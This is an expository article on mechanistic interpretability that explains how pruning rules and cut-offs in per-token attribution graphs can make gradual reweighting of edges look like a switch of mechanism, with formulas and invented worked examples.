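# How pruning cut-offs in attribution graphs can make gradual reweighting look like a switch of mechanism

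## Attribution graphs and comparisons between generated tokens

An attribution graph is a directed, weighted graph of the internal contributions that led a language model to produce one output token on one prompt. Each node represents a small part of the model's computation, and the weight of each edge is how much one part contributed to another. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that much later work uses.

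Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, too many to read, so researchers remove the weak ones and study the rest. This loses some detail in a single graph, but it can mislead someone comparing the graphs for two successive output tokens. If an edge appears in one graph and not the other, they may conclude that the model began to compute its answer in a different way. That may be true, but the edge may also have been present both times, slightly above the cut-off for one token and slightly below it for the next.

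### A separate graph for each token

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position in the text and update it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier positions, then an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately and adds its result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to pick the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation with one more position. Since no position can attend to later ones, only the last position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language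 Models* (2026) points out.

An attribution graph explains one pass of this loop. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *circuit-tracer* starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten, and traces their logits back to the prompt. An answer of forty tokens therefore has forty graphs. This practice predates transcoder-based graphs. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) also extracted a separate graph for each prediction, working down from the top of the residual stream. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead uses the term for a single graph over a whole generation, with tokens as nodes and the influence of each token on later ones as edges. In what follows, an attribution graph always has one target token, the output token whose production it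 explains.

### Features, nodes and edges

Individual neurons make poor nodes, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a model's MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. It computes

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where h is the MLP's input, ĥ the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output, W_enc and W_dec learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec learned constants, and f an activation function that never gives a negative result. Each entry of z is a feature. Training pushes most features to zero on any given token, and Hanna and colleagues note that z often has 32 times as many entries as h, or more. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active on a token. Theirs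 was a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. Per-layer transcoders, which are cheaper and more common in open models, stay within one layer.

The graph has four kinds of node. A feature node is one active feature at one position, so a feature active at two positions has two nodes. Input nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the vectors the model starts with. Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Output nodes are the logits of the candidate next tokens. Only feature and output nodes have incoming edges; error nodes have none because nothing in the graph explains them. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" have positive edges to features that promote a D in the right place, and these in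 turn support a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. In an ordinary transformer, w(s→t) would not be constant, because attention patterns and the normalisation of the residual stream both change with the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze both at their values on the prompt. This leaves only linear routes from source to target, which run along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry information between positions. w(s→t) is the sum over all these routes, and every route through a head includes the head's attention from the later position to the earlier one. The edge between the same two features can therefore be stronger or weaker at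 another position simply because a head attended slightly more or less.

Freezing makes every route linear, so a feature's input before its activation function is the sum of its incoming edges (plus a fixed constant, where the transcoder has one). If edges of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 enter a feature, its input is 3.0. Changing the 1.5 to 1.4 would lower the input to 2.9, so the two cases differ only in degree. The only real step in the system is at the activation function. If a source feature's input is too low, its activation is zero, and so are all its outgoing edges. This step is part of the transcoder and is separate from the cut-off a researcher later applies to the finished graph.

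Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Its graph contains direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the interesting step, in which attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time.

### Graphs of heads and MLP blocks

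Automated circuit discovery is an older line of work that uses coarser graphs. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use attention heads, MLP blocks, embeddings and logits as nodes, with a separate copy of each at every token position. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that is said to account for a given behaviour. They describe it as a binary mask that either includes or excludes each edge of the graph. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit counts as faithful if the model still shows the behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit by replacing those activations with zeros or averages.

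Edges in these graphs get their scores from activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt x and on a counterfactual prompt x′, then repeats the run on x with one edge's value swapped for the value it had on x′. One such prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with 1701 as the starting year in the counterfactual. If M is a measure of the behaviour, here the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, the edge's score is

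M(x | e = e_x′) − M(x)

ACDC, an early automated method, repeats such tests and drops the edges that fail them. This requires a run for every edge, so edge attribution patching replaces the swap with a linear estimate, (z*_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M(x). This is the dot product of the difference in the upstream node's output between the two prompts and the gradient of M at the downstream node's input.

A patching score and an attribution-graph weight are different quantities, so their sizes should not be compared. The patching score measures an edge's effect on the final output relative to a chosen counterfactual. The attribution-graph weight, A(s→t), measures a direct contribution to the next node and needs no counterfactual. Both are continuous, though, and the decision to keep or drop an edge comes afterwards.

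### From different edges to a different mechanism

Researchers now regularly build attribution graphs for successive parts of a model's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each step of a model's reasoning, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected reasoning tokens and combines the results into sentence-level graphs. When the graphs for tokens t and t+1 contain different edges, a reader might infer that the model changed mechanism between them.

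*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) compares pairs of tokens in the same answer by taking the 100 prompt features with the strongest attributions to each token and computing the overlap of the two sets. Neighbouring tokens shared many features, but beyond a gap of about ten tokens the overlap was no higher than with a random other answer to the same prompt. The paper concludes that attribution patterns become "substantially reconfigured over longer generated spans". A top-100 list is itself a cut-off, since the feature in 101st place counts as absent. The paper also reports a distance that uses the full attribution vectors, and there the advantage of nearby tokens disappears at a gap of about 13, so the cut-off alone does not explain the decline. However, this distance is a sum of absolute differences, which can grow large through many small shifts as easily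 as through a few big ones, so it does not establish that the mechanism changed.

The inference needs four premises. The nodes of the two graphs must be matched correctly. Any edge missing from a graph must have made a negligible contribution. The graphs must describe the model itself, not only its transcoder substitute. Finally, different edges must mean a different computation.

The premise about absent edges is the weakest one for pruned graphs. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Pruning therefore accounts for nearly every missing edge, so an edge's absence alone is very weak evidence that a contribution stopped.

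The evidence that the graphs describe the model is fair but not strong. Over 20 prompts, the same researchers found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of actually removing the first feature. Discrepancies between the substitute model and the real one grow over the layers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits. A change between two tokens that runs through error nodes, or through the choice of where to attend, could alter many visible edges without the graph showing its cause.

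*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides direct evidence that different edges need not mean a different computation. It held the task fixed and varied only how common the input tokens were, and discovery methods returned structurally distinct circuits that implemented the same computation. Lindsey and colleagues make a related point when they call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers, and traces of the same program will differ whenever the inputs do.

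None of this makes claims about separate mechanisms hopeless. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, also used a cut-off, on how well each neuron's activation distinguishes the sums at one digit position, to pick out sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. They did not stop at the observation that the sets were largely distinct. They replaced the activations of one set with those from another sum and checked that mainly the corresponding digit changed. (In most of their models the whole answer is a single token, so theirs is a claim about parts of one output and not about a switch between tokens.)

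### Which node corresponds to which

Graphs for two successive tokens have much in common. Adding a token at the end of a text leaves every earlier position unchanged, since no position attends to later ones. The old positions keep the same active features, the same activations and the same frozen attention between them, so an edge between two features at those positions has exactly the same weight A(s→t) in both full graphs. If the edge survives pruning in only one graph, either its importance for the target changed or the cut-off fell in a different place. Software can also introduce a difference before pruning. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, and that selection can change with the target.

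The later graph differs most from the earlier one at the end of the text, where it has one more position and a different output. The features at its last position have no obvious counterparts in the earlier graph. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and a "say a sport" feature is active at position 10 when the model produces the eleventh token and at position 11 when it produces the twelfth, raising the output logit both times. Comparing the two graphs requires deciding whether to treat these as the same node.

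If edges are matched by absolute position, the edge from the sport feature to the output counts as one edge lost and another gained between successive tokens, even though the feature played the same role both times. *The Validation Gap* (2025) matches edges this way, computing the overlap of two circuits separately at each token position. This suits circuits found on prompts with one fixed layout, but it guarantees a difference between successive tokens.

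Matching nodes by relative position, counting back from the last token, pairs the two sport nodes but misaligns everything else. A name at position 4 is six places back in the earlier graph and seven in the later one, so edges from the prompt no longer match between the graphs.

One can also merge positions, keeping a single node per feature wherever it is active. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which merges features within each turn of a conversation, estimates about 5,000 candidate nodes for a ten-turn exchange of 250 tokens, against 128,000 with a node per token. But merging can distort the scores. Haklay and colleagues give the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. The scores sum to zero, so an important edge drops to the bottom of the ranking. Merging can also make edges with modest scores at many positions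 rank above edges with a large score at one. They measured both effects in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and the inflation of modest scores changed 17.5%; in control comparisons between subsets of the data, under 4% changed. Merging can also hide a real switch. If the model takes its information from one name for the first token and from a different name for the second, the merged edge may look the same in both graphs.

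Their solution is a schema that labels stretches of text by the role they play. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although they differ in length, and the method adds up edge scores between roles instead of between positions. In two models and three tasks, circuits built this way gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignore position. Schemas were meant for comparing different prompts, so using them on successive tokens of one answer is an extrapolation, though it seems a natural one. The names and verbs of the prompt would keep their roles from one graph to the next, while a role such as "end of text" would move along with the output. The researcher would still have to make some choices. For example, position 10 is the end of the text in the earlier graph and an ordinary position in the later one, so its features in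 the earlier graph could be matched with those at position 10 in the later graph or with those at the new end of the text. The measured overlap will depend on which match the researcher picks.

Cho and colleagues avoid having to match sources between tokens by keeping only the direct contributions of prompt features, so every generated token has the same list of possible sources. This leaves out all multi-step paths and any contribution from the generated text. When they recomputed the attributions with earlier output tokens among the sources, the output's share of the total grew steadily and equalled the prompt's around the 25th token. By the 30th token it had reached about 55%, so a comparison limited to prompt features covers less than half of the contributions late in an answer.

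## The rules that decide which nodes and edges are kept

To prune a graph, a researcher chooses how to score its nodes and edges, for example by the size of their weights or their estimated effect on the output, and then chooses a rule that uses the scores to decide which to keep. Papers tend to report the rule as a single number, but these numbers are not comparable between methods. In one method, a cut-off of 0.8 means that the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the graph's total influence. In another, a cut-off of 0.03 means that an edge must supply more than 3% of a node's input to be kept.

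### Five families of rule

Suppose a graph has m edges with scores s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_m, none of them negative. (Many methods take absolute values first, so an edge that strongly suppresses its target ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.) An absolute cut-off keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value τ. A cut-off relative to the strongest edge keeps every edge with a score of at least r · s₁, where r is a fraction such as 0.2. Top-k keeps the k edges with the highest scores. A cumulative cut-off keeps the strongest edges until they account for a share p of the total, so it uses the smallest k for which

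s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k ≥ p · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m)

With a loss limit, the researcher removes edges while watching the model's output, and keeps any edge whose removal would change the output too much. This rule doesn't require a ranking.

Each rule holds a different quantity constant from one graph to the next. The table below shows the rules applied to two invented graphs with six edges each. The scores in each graph add up to 100, but one edge has half the total in graph A (50, 20, 12, 10, 5, 3), while the scores in graph B are more even (25, 20, 18, 15, 12, 10).

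| Rule | What stays the same in every graph | Kept in graph A | Kept in graph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut-off, τ = 14 | The score an edge needs | 2 edges, 70% of the total | 4 edges, 78% |
| Relative cut-off, r = 0.2 | The score an edge needs, as a fraction of the strongest | 4 edges, 92% | 6 edges, 100% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | The number of edges | 3 edges, 82% | 3 edges, 63% |
| Cumulative cut-off, p = 0.8 | The minimum share of the total | 3 edges, 82% | 5 edges, 90% |
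| Loss limit | The change in output that the researcher accepts | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Both graphs contain an edge with a score of 12. Top-k keeps it in graph A, where it ranks third, and drops it in graph B, where it ranks fifth. An absolute cut-off always treats equal scores the same, but the edges it keeps depend on the overall scale of the scores. If every score in graph A were ten times larger, the absolute cut-off would keep all six edges, while the relative, top-k and cumulative rules would choose the same edges as before.

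The rule also determines what a reader can learn from the size of a pruned graph. Top-k keeps the same number of edges in every graph, so the count is uninformative. Under a cumulative cut-off, a graph with more even scores needs more edges to reach the same share, so the count reflects how evenly the scores are spread. But two graphs that differ in size after pruning may have had exactly the same connections before it.

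### Influence as a score

Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative cut-off twice, once for nodes and once for edges. They rank nodes by influence, which adds up a node's contributions to the output over all direct and indirect paths, ignoring their signs. Scoring each node by the weight of its direct edge to the output would be simpler, but it would miss nodes that act through other nodes.

The calculation starts with a matrix A of absolute weights, where A[j,i] is the weight of the edge from node i to node j. The algorithm then divides every row by its sum, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. After this step, A[j,i] is the share of node j's input that comes from node i. (Token embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.)

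The next step extends these shares from single edges to paths. If a feature supplies 60% of the output's input, and a prompt token supplies 80% of that feature's input, then the token supplies 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the output's input through that feature. The matrix A² adds up such products over all paths of two edges, A³ does so for paths of three edges, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

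B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards through the layers, so there is a longest path, and all the terms beyond it are zero. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit facts stored in a model, relies on the same property and adds up the terms step by step instead of computing the inverse.

Finally, the algorithm weights each output node by the probability that the model gives to its token:

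influence(i) = Σ_j p_j · B[j,i]

Here j runs over the output nodes and p_j is the probability of token j. (The published pseudocode writes this product as B times the vector of probabilities. With its own indexing that would give zero for every node, so anyone who implements it needs to transpose B.)

For example, suppose the output node has a probability of 1 and receives 6 from feature F1, −3 from feature F2, and 1 directly from the prompt token E1. F1 receives 4 from E1 and 1 from another prompt token, E2. F2 receives 2 from each token. In absolute value, F1 then supplies 0.6 of the output's input, F2 supplies 0.3 and E1 supplies 0.1. E1 has a total influence of 0.73, made up of 0.1 directly, 0.6 × 0.8 through F1 and 0.3 × 0.5 through F2. The total influence of F1 is 0.60, that of F2 is 0.30 and that of E2 is 0.27.

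A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk chooses among the inputs with probabilities equal to their shares. In the example, the four influences add up to 1.9 because the walk visits 1.9 nodes on average. A long path adds to the total once for every node on it, so 80% of total influence is not the same as 80% of the output logit. Ameisen and colleagues say that the cut-offs correspond only "very roughly speaking" to a percentage of influence on the logits.

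The calculation discards the sign of a feature's effect and the absolute size of its input. F2 lowers the output logit, but its influence would be the same if it raised the logit by the same amount. If both of F1's incoming weights were ten times larger and its outgoing weight were unchanged, every influence would stay the same.

There is some evidence for ranking nodes by influence. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of this change better than the feature's direct edge weight to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. However, this result doesn't show where to cut the ranking off.

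### Pruning nodes, then edges

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence, computes a running total, and keeps nodes as long as the running total is at most 80%. In the example, the running total is 38% after E1, 70% after F1 and 86% after F2. E1 and F1 stay. F2 would take the total past 80%, so it goes, and E2 goes with it. (The output node has no outgoing edges and therefore no influence of its own, so the software has to exempt it.)

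The algorithm then normalises the weights again and recomputes influence on the smaller graph. The output's only remaining inputs are F1, with weight 6, and E1, with weight 1, so F1's share of the output's input rises from 60% to 86% even though its edge weight has not changed. Shares in a pruned graph depend on which other nodes survived, so they are not directly comparable between two graphs that kept different nodes.

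The score of an edge is the share it supplies to its target node, multiplied by the influence of that target:

score(i→j) = A[j,i] · influence(j)

If the target is an output node, its probability replaces its influence in the edge's score. The score is the probability that the random walk uses that edge. An edge can therefore rank low either because it supplies little of its target's input or because its target has little influence on the output.

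The algorithm sorts the edges by this score, finds the edge at which the running total reaches 98% of the total, and keeps every edge that scores at least as high. In the example, the edges from E1 to F1 and from F1 to the output both score 0.86, and the direct edge from E1 to the output scores 0.14. The two stronger edges make up only 92% of the total, so the algorithm keeps the third too.

The node rule drops the node that takes the running total past the limit, while the edge rule keeps the edge that does so. This difference could matter because dropping a node also removes all its edges. If the example had kept F2, the final graph would have five edges instead of three. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, the documentation for a website where researchers create and share attribution graphs, describes a node rule that keeps the smallest set reaching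 the limit, which would include F2. Two programs can therefore produce different graphs from the same weights and cut-off, although in a graph with hundreds of nodes the difference is only one node and its edges.

These settings produce the 500-fold reduction in edges mentioned earlier. The number of nodes typically falls by a factor of only about 10, and both figures vary with the length of the prompt. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A rough calculation suggests that the node cut-off removes most of the edges. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so ten times fewer nodes should leave about a hundred times fewer edges, and the edge cut-off would account for the remaining factor of about five. If this is right, most of the missing edges were removed because a node at one end fell below the node cut-off,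 regardless of the edges' own scores.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of the two values arbitrary and say they made it by hand, to balance keeping important paths against producing a graph that people can read. Nothing in the method implies that 80% separates the parts of a mechanism from noise.

Keeping a fixed share of influence does not fix the size of the pruned graph either. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the same 80% and 98% cut-offs to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that processes text and image information in separate streams. For 51 target features in the image stream, the median pruned graph had 310 nodes and 16,297 edges. For 35 target features in the text stream, it had 493 nodes and 61,240 edges, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning. The likely reason is that influence was less concentrated in the text graphs.

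### Settings in current tools

A cut-off of 0.8 for nodes is now close to standard, but the cut-off for edges varies. Version 0.5.0 of the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues, released from a fork of the main code, defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. The pruning example in the library's paper uses 0.8 and 0.95. Neuronpedia gives 0.8 and 0.98 as example values in its format for uploaded graphs. The sample requests in a copy of the documentation for Neuronpedia's graph-generation server use 0.8 and 0.85. These are only examples, and the site itself may use different values.

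An edge cut-off of 0.98 discards about 2% of the total score, 0.95 about 5%, and 0.85 about 15%. A graph made with a lower cut-off will therefore be missing edges that appear in one made with a higher cut-off, even if nothing in the model differs. Neuronpedia's file format has fields for recording the pruning settings, but they are optional.

The Neuronpedia website adds a further cut-off when it displays a graph. Each node in the graph file can carry an influence value, which the website uses to hide more nodes, so two people can open the same file and see different nodes.

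Some selection happens before the 80% rule applies. Hanna and colleagues use a cumulative cut-off and a maximum number to choose which output tokens to trace. The limit of 7,500 features mentioned earlier, which is also the default in version 0.5.0, is a top-k rule. A limit is needed because the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar procedure for long prompts. It computes the incoming edges of the most influential nodes first, treats all unexplored nodes as errors, updates its estimates of influence as it proceeds, and stops after exploring a set number of nodes.

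A limit on the number of features could make the graphs for successive tokens differ, because each generated token lengthens the text and adds active features. If about 88 features were active at each position, as in the 18-layer research model, graphs with a limit of 7,500 would include every active feature until the text reached about 85 tokens, and would leave some out after that.

### Cut-offs for one node or one layer at a time

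When a cumulative cut-off covers the whole graph, every edge competes with every other edge. Some methods make more local comparisons. In *Information Flow Routes*, which dates from 2024, the nodes are the vectors for each token at each layer. Every such vector y is a sum of incoming vectors z₁ + … + z_m, which arrive through attention heads, MLP blocks or the residual stream. The importance of an incoming vector depends on how close it lies to the sum:

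proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector gets no importance at all if it is at least as far from y as a vector of zeros would be.

The search begins with the final vector at the last position. It keeps each incoming edge whose importance exceeds τ, moves to the nodes where those edges start, and repeats the test there. The importances of a node's inputs add up to 1, so τ is a cut-off on an edge's share of the input to one node, not on its absolute size. At τ = 0.04, no node can keep more than 24 incoming edges. The paper uses this value for its example graph, 0.03 for experiments on attention heads in GPT-2 small, and 0.01 for statistics on Llama 2.

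This rule does not multiply shares along a path. An edge that supplies 5% of a node's input passes a cut-off of 0.04 even if that node supplies only 5% of the output's input. Along that path, the edge accounts for only 0.25% of the output's input. The influence score of Ameisen and colleagues would rank such an edge very low, so one rule can keep an edge that the other removes.

The size of the pieces being scored also affects which ones are kept. Ferrando and Voita, who developed the method, applied the cut-off to each attention head's contribution from each position, then renormalised the remaining contributions and summed them into edges. They did not notice significant differences from applying the cut-off to whole edges. They also point out that MLP blocks tend to score higher than attention heads because the method splits attention into many parts and leaves each MLP block whole. A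 researcher could set separate cut-offs for the two, though Ferrando and Voita did not try this.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study why a model chose a wrong token over a correct alternative. They trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the layers and weight each edge by its relevance, which is the part of this difference that passes along it. They prune edges in one of two ways. The first applies the same fixed cut-off on absolute relevance to every pair of layers. The second sets a separate cut-off for each pair, keeping the strongest edges up to and including the one that brings their running total to a chosen share.

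Tan and colleagues recommend the fixed cut-off when relevance has a similar scale in all layers. Otherwise it could remove nearly every edge between layers with small values. The cumulative rule keeps a set share of the relevance in each pair of layers, but an edge it keeps in one pair may be much weaker than an edge it removes in another. In their own analysis, they combined the two, dropping nodes with absolute relevance below 0.01 and keeping edges up to 85% of the relevance in each pair of layers.

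A final step removes every node that no longer has a directed path to the last layer at the last position. Whether an edge is kept can therefore depend on other edges nearer the output. If a node's only edge towards the output falls below the cut-off, the node is removed along with all its incoming edges, however strong they are. The search in *Information Flow Routes* has the same effect because it never reaches nodes whose outgoing edges all fall below the cut-off.

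### Removing edges until the output changes

The rules described so far do not check whether the remaining graph can still produce the behaviour. A loss limit makes this check part of the selection. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the problem, which is to find the smallest circuit C such that

φ(C) ≥ θ

where φ measures how well the circuit preserves the behaviour and θ is the lowest value that the researcher accepts. An exhaustive search is impossible, since a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ possible subsets of edges.

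Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC as a greedy alternative. It starts with the full graph, usually of attention heads and MLP blocks, and works backwards from the output. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time with their counterfactual values and measures how far the resulting output distribution is from that of the intact model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart, averaged over a set of prompts. If G is the full graph, H the current one, and H′ the current one without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

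D_KL(G ‖ H′) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than the threshold τ. On the task of giving a valid end year for a war, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result. Suppose two attention heads do the same job. Removing either one barely changes the model's output while the other is in place, so ACDC removes the edge it tests first, and the remaining edge then becomes essential. ACDC normally tests edges from later layers to earlier ones, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

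The limit in their algorithm also applies to each removal, not to the total. Many removals that each cost slightly less than τ could add up to a large loss, and the example above had almost 32,000 removals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead requires the total divergence D_KL(G ‖ H′) to stay below τ. This limits the damage to the circuit as a whole, but it makes each decision depend on how much of the allowance earlier removals have used. In both versions, a larger τ gives a smaller circuit that departs further from the model's output.

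The choice of loss measure also affects which edges are kept. An edge is always removed if removing it improves the measure. GPT-2 small has attention heads that work against the correct answer when it has to name which of two people receives something. ACDC could not recover these heads when it used the difference between the two names' logits, and with KL divergence it found them only when the threshold τ was very small. A graph without these heads would misrepresent how the model reaches its answer, even if it reproduced the answer well.

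ACDC is hard to use for comparisons between generated tokens because it is slow and needs a matching counterfactual for every prompt. Ferrando and Voita cite figures showing that its repeated runs of the model took eight minutes for one task with 50 examples. Their own method took five seconds. A token in the middle of a free-form answer also has no ready-made counterfactual. Attribution graphs with a cumulative cut-off avoid both problems, but they do not check the effect on the output directly.

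That check can make a large difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching, on circuits of matched size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%.

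## How a small change in weight makes an edge appear or vanish

Whatever rule a researcher chooses, pruning ends in a yes-or-no decision about each edge. If s is the edge's score and τ the cut-off, the decision is

k = 1[s > τ]

which equals 1 if the score exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise. A comparison that asks only which edges two graphs share uses k and ignores s. With a cut-off of 0.10, it registers no change when a score falls from 0.50 to 0.11, but it registers the loss of an edge when a score falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

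Other fields that prune networks have the same problem. Panachakel (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity*, uses this formula for brain networks built from electrical recordings, and notes that a measure of the pruned network can stay the same despite large changes in the weights until an edge crosses τ, and then jump. Thomas and Blitzstein (2011), in *Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies*, a statistical study of cut-offs in networks, trace objections to splitting a continuous quantity in two back to 1939. In their example, doctors class a person with a body-mass index above 30 as obese, although someone at 30.5 hardly differs from an otherwise identical person at 29.5.

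Thomas and Blitzstein also distinguish structural zeros, where no connection exists, from signal zeros, where a connection exists but carries so little that the network could do without it. Pruning gives both the same value, k = 0. Most edges missing from a pruned attribution graph are closer to signal zeros, since they had a weight before pruning.

### The crossing condition

Let s_t and s_t+1 be an edge's scores in the graphs for two successive tokens. With the same cut-off in both graphs, the edge changes status exactly when

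min(s_t, s_t+1) ≤ τ < max(s_t, s_t+1)

An edge appears or vanishes when its score crosses the pruning cut-off. The two scores only need to lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the difference between them can be arbitrarily small.

If no edge's score moves by more than δ, only edges with |s_t − τ| ≤ δ can appear or vanish, where s_t is the edge's starting score and τ is the cut-off. If τ is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, those are the edges with starting scores between 0.08 and 0.12. Not all of them will cross the cut-off, because some scores will move away from it and others won't move far enough.

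A top-k rule has no fixed τ, but its boundary works in much the same way. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), which studies rankings of training data, points out that an item can enter or leave the top k only if its rank crosses the line between places k and k+1. Every item that leaves lets another in. If L items leave, the two lists share k − L items out of the k + L found in either, so

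Jaccard overlap = (k − L) / (k + L)

A single swap at the boundary therefore lowers the overlap to 0.60 when k is 4, but only to 0.98 when k is 100.

### An example with six edges

The table below shows an invented graph with six edges. The scores are shares of the total, and the cut-off is 0.10.

| Edge | Share at token t | Share at token t+1 | In the pruned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Both times |
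| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Both times |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Only at t |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Only at t |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Only at t+1 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Only at t+1 |

Each pruned graph has four edges, and the two graphs share only edges 1 and 2, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Yet edges 3 and 4 each lost 0.02 and edges 5 and 6 each gained 0.02, so only 4% of the total weight moved. Before pruning, both graphs contained all six edges, and the two strongest had the same weights in both.

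Both graphs keep all six edges at a cut-off of 0.08 and only edges 1 and 2 at 0.12, so the overlap is 1 in both cases. Any cut-off from 0.09 up to just under 0.11 gives an overlap of 0.33. A researcher who chose 0.10 would report that half the edges had been replaced, while one who chose 0.08 or 0.12 would report no change.

Changing the type of rule wouldn't necessarily help. A top-4 rule keeps the same edges as the cut-off of 0.10. So does a cumulative rule that keeps the smallest set of edges reaching 80%, because in both graphs the three largest edges add up to 71% and the fourth brings the total to 82%.

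The example is close to a worst case, because every edge near the cut-off moved towards it and crossed. If edge 3 had risen to 0.13 and edge 6 had fallen to 0.07, while edges 4 and 5 moved as in the table, just as much weight would have moved, but only two edges would have crossed the cut-off and the overlap would have been 3/5.

A few edges crossing the cut-off can also change the overall shape of a graph. Thomas and Blitzstein simulated a network of 100 nodes arranged in a ring, with ties of random strength. They chose a cut-off that kept a large connected group of nodes, and the pruned network looked like a ring. They then drew a second network from the same random process and applied the same cut-off. The result looked like a line, with twice the diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between nodes). One node sat on the ring in the first network and on the periphery of the second.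 The simulation redrew every tie, so it does not show the effect of a slight drift in weights.

Small changes in weight are especially likely to affect claims about paths, because a path survives pruning only if all its edges do. If each edge on a four-step path had an independent 5% chance of dropping below the cut-off, the whole path would survive 81% of the time.

### How many crossings to expect

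Suppose an edge's score rises by some amount Δ between the two tokens. The edge crosses the cut-off if it started in the band of width Δ just below τ. An edge whose score falls by Δ crosses if it started in the band of the same width just above τ. Let f be the density of the scores, meaning the fraction of edges per unit of score. If f is nearly constant across the band, about f(τ) · Δ of all edges start inside it. Averaging over changes of different sizes, and multiplying by the number of edges N, gives

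expected number of crossings ≈ N · f(τ) · E|Δs|

where E|Δs| is the average absolute change in score.

The estimate assumes a fixed cut-off and small changes that are unrelated to the scores. In the six-edge example, the changes were strongly related to the scores, since the edges just above the cut-off fell and those just below it rose. If each of those four edges had been equally likely to move either way, two would have crossed on average.

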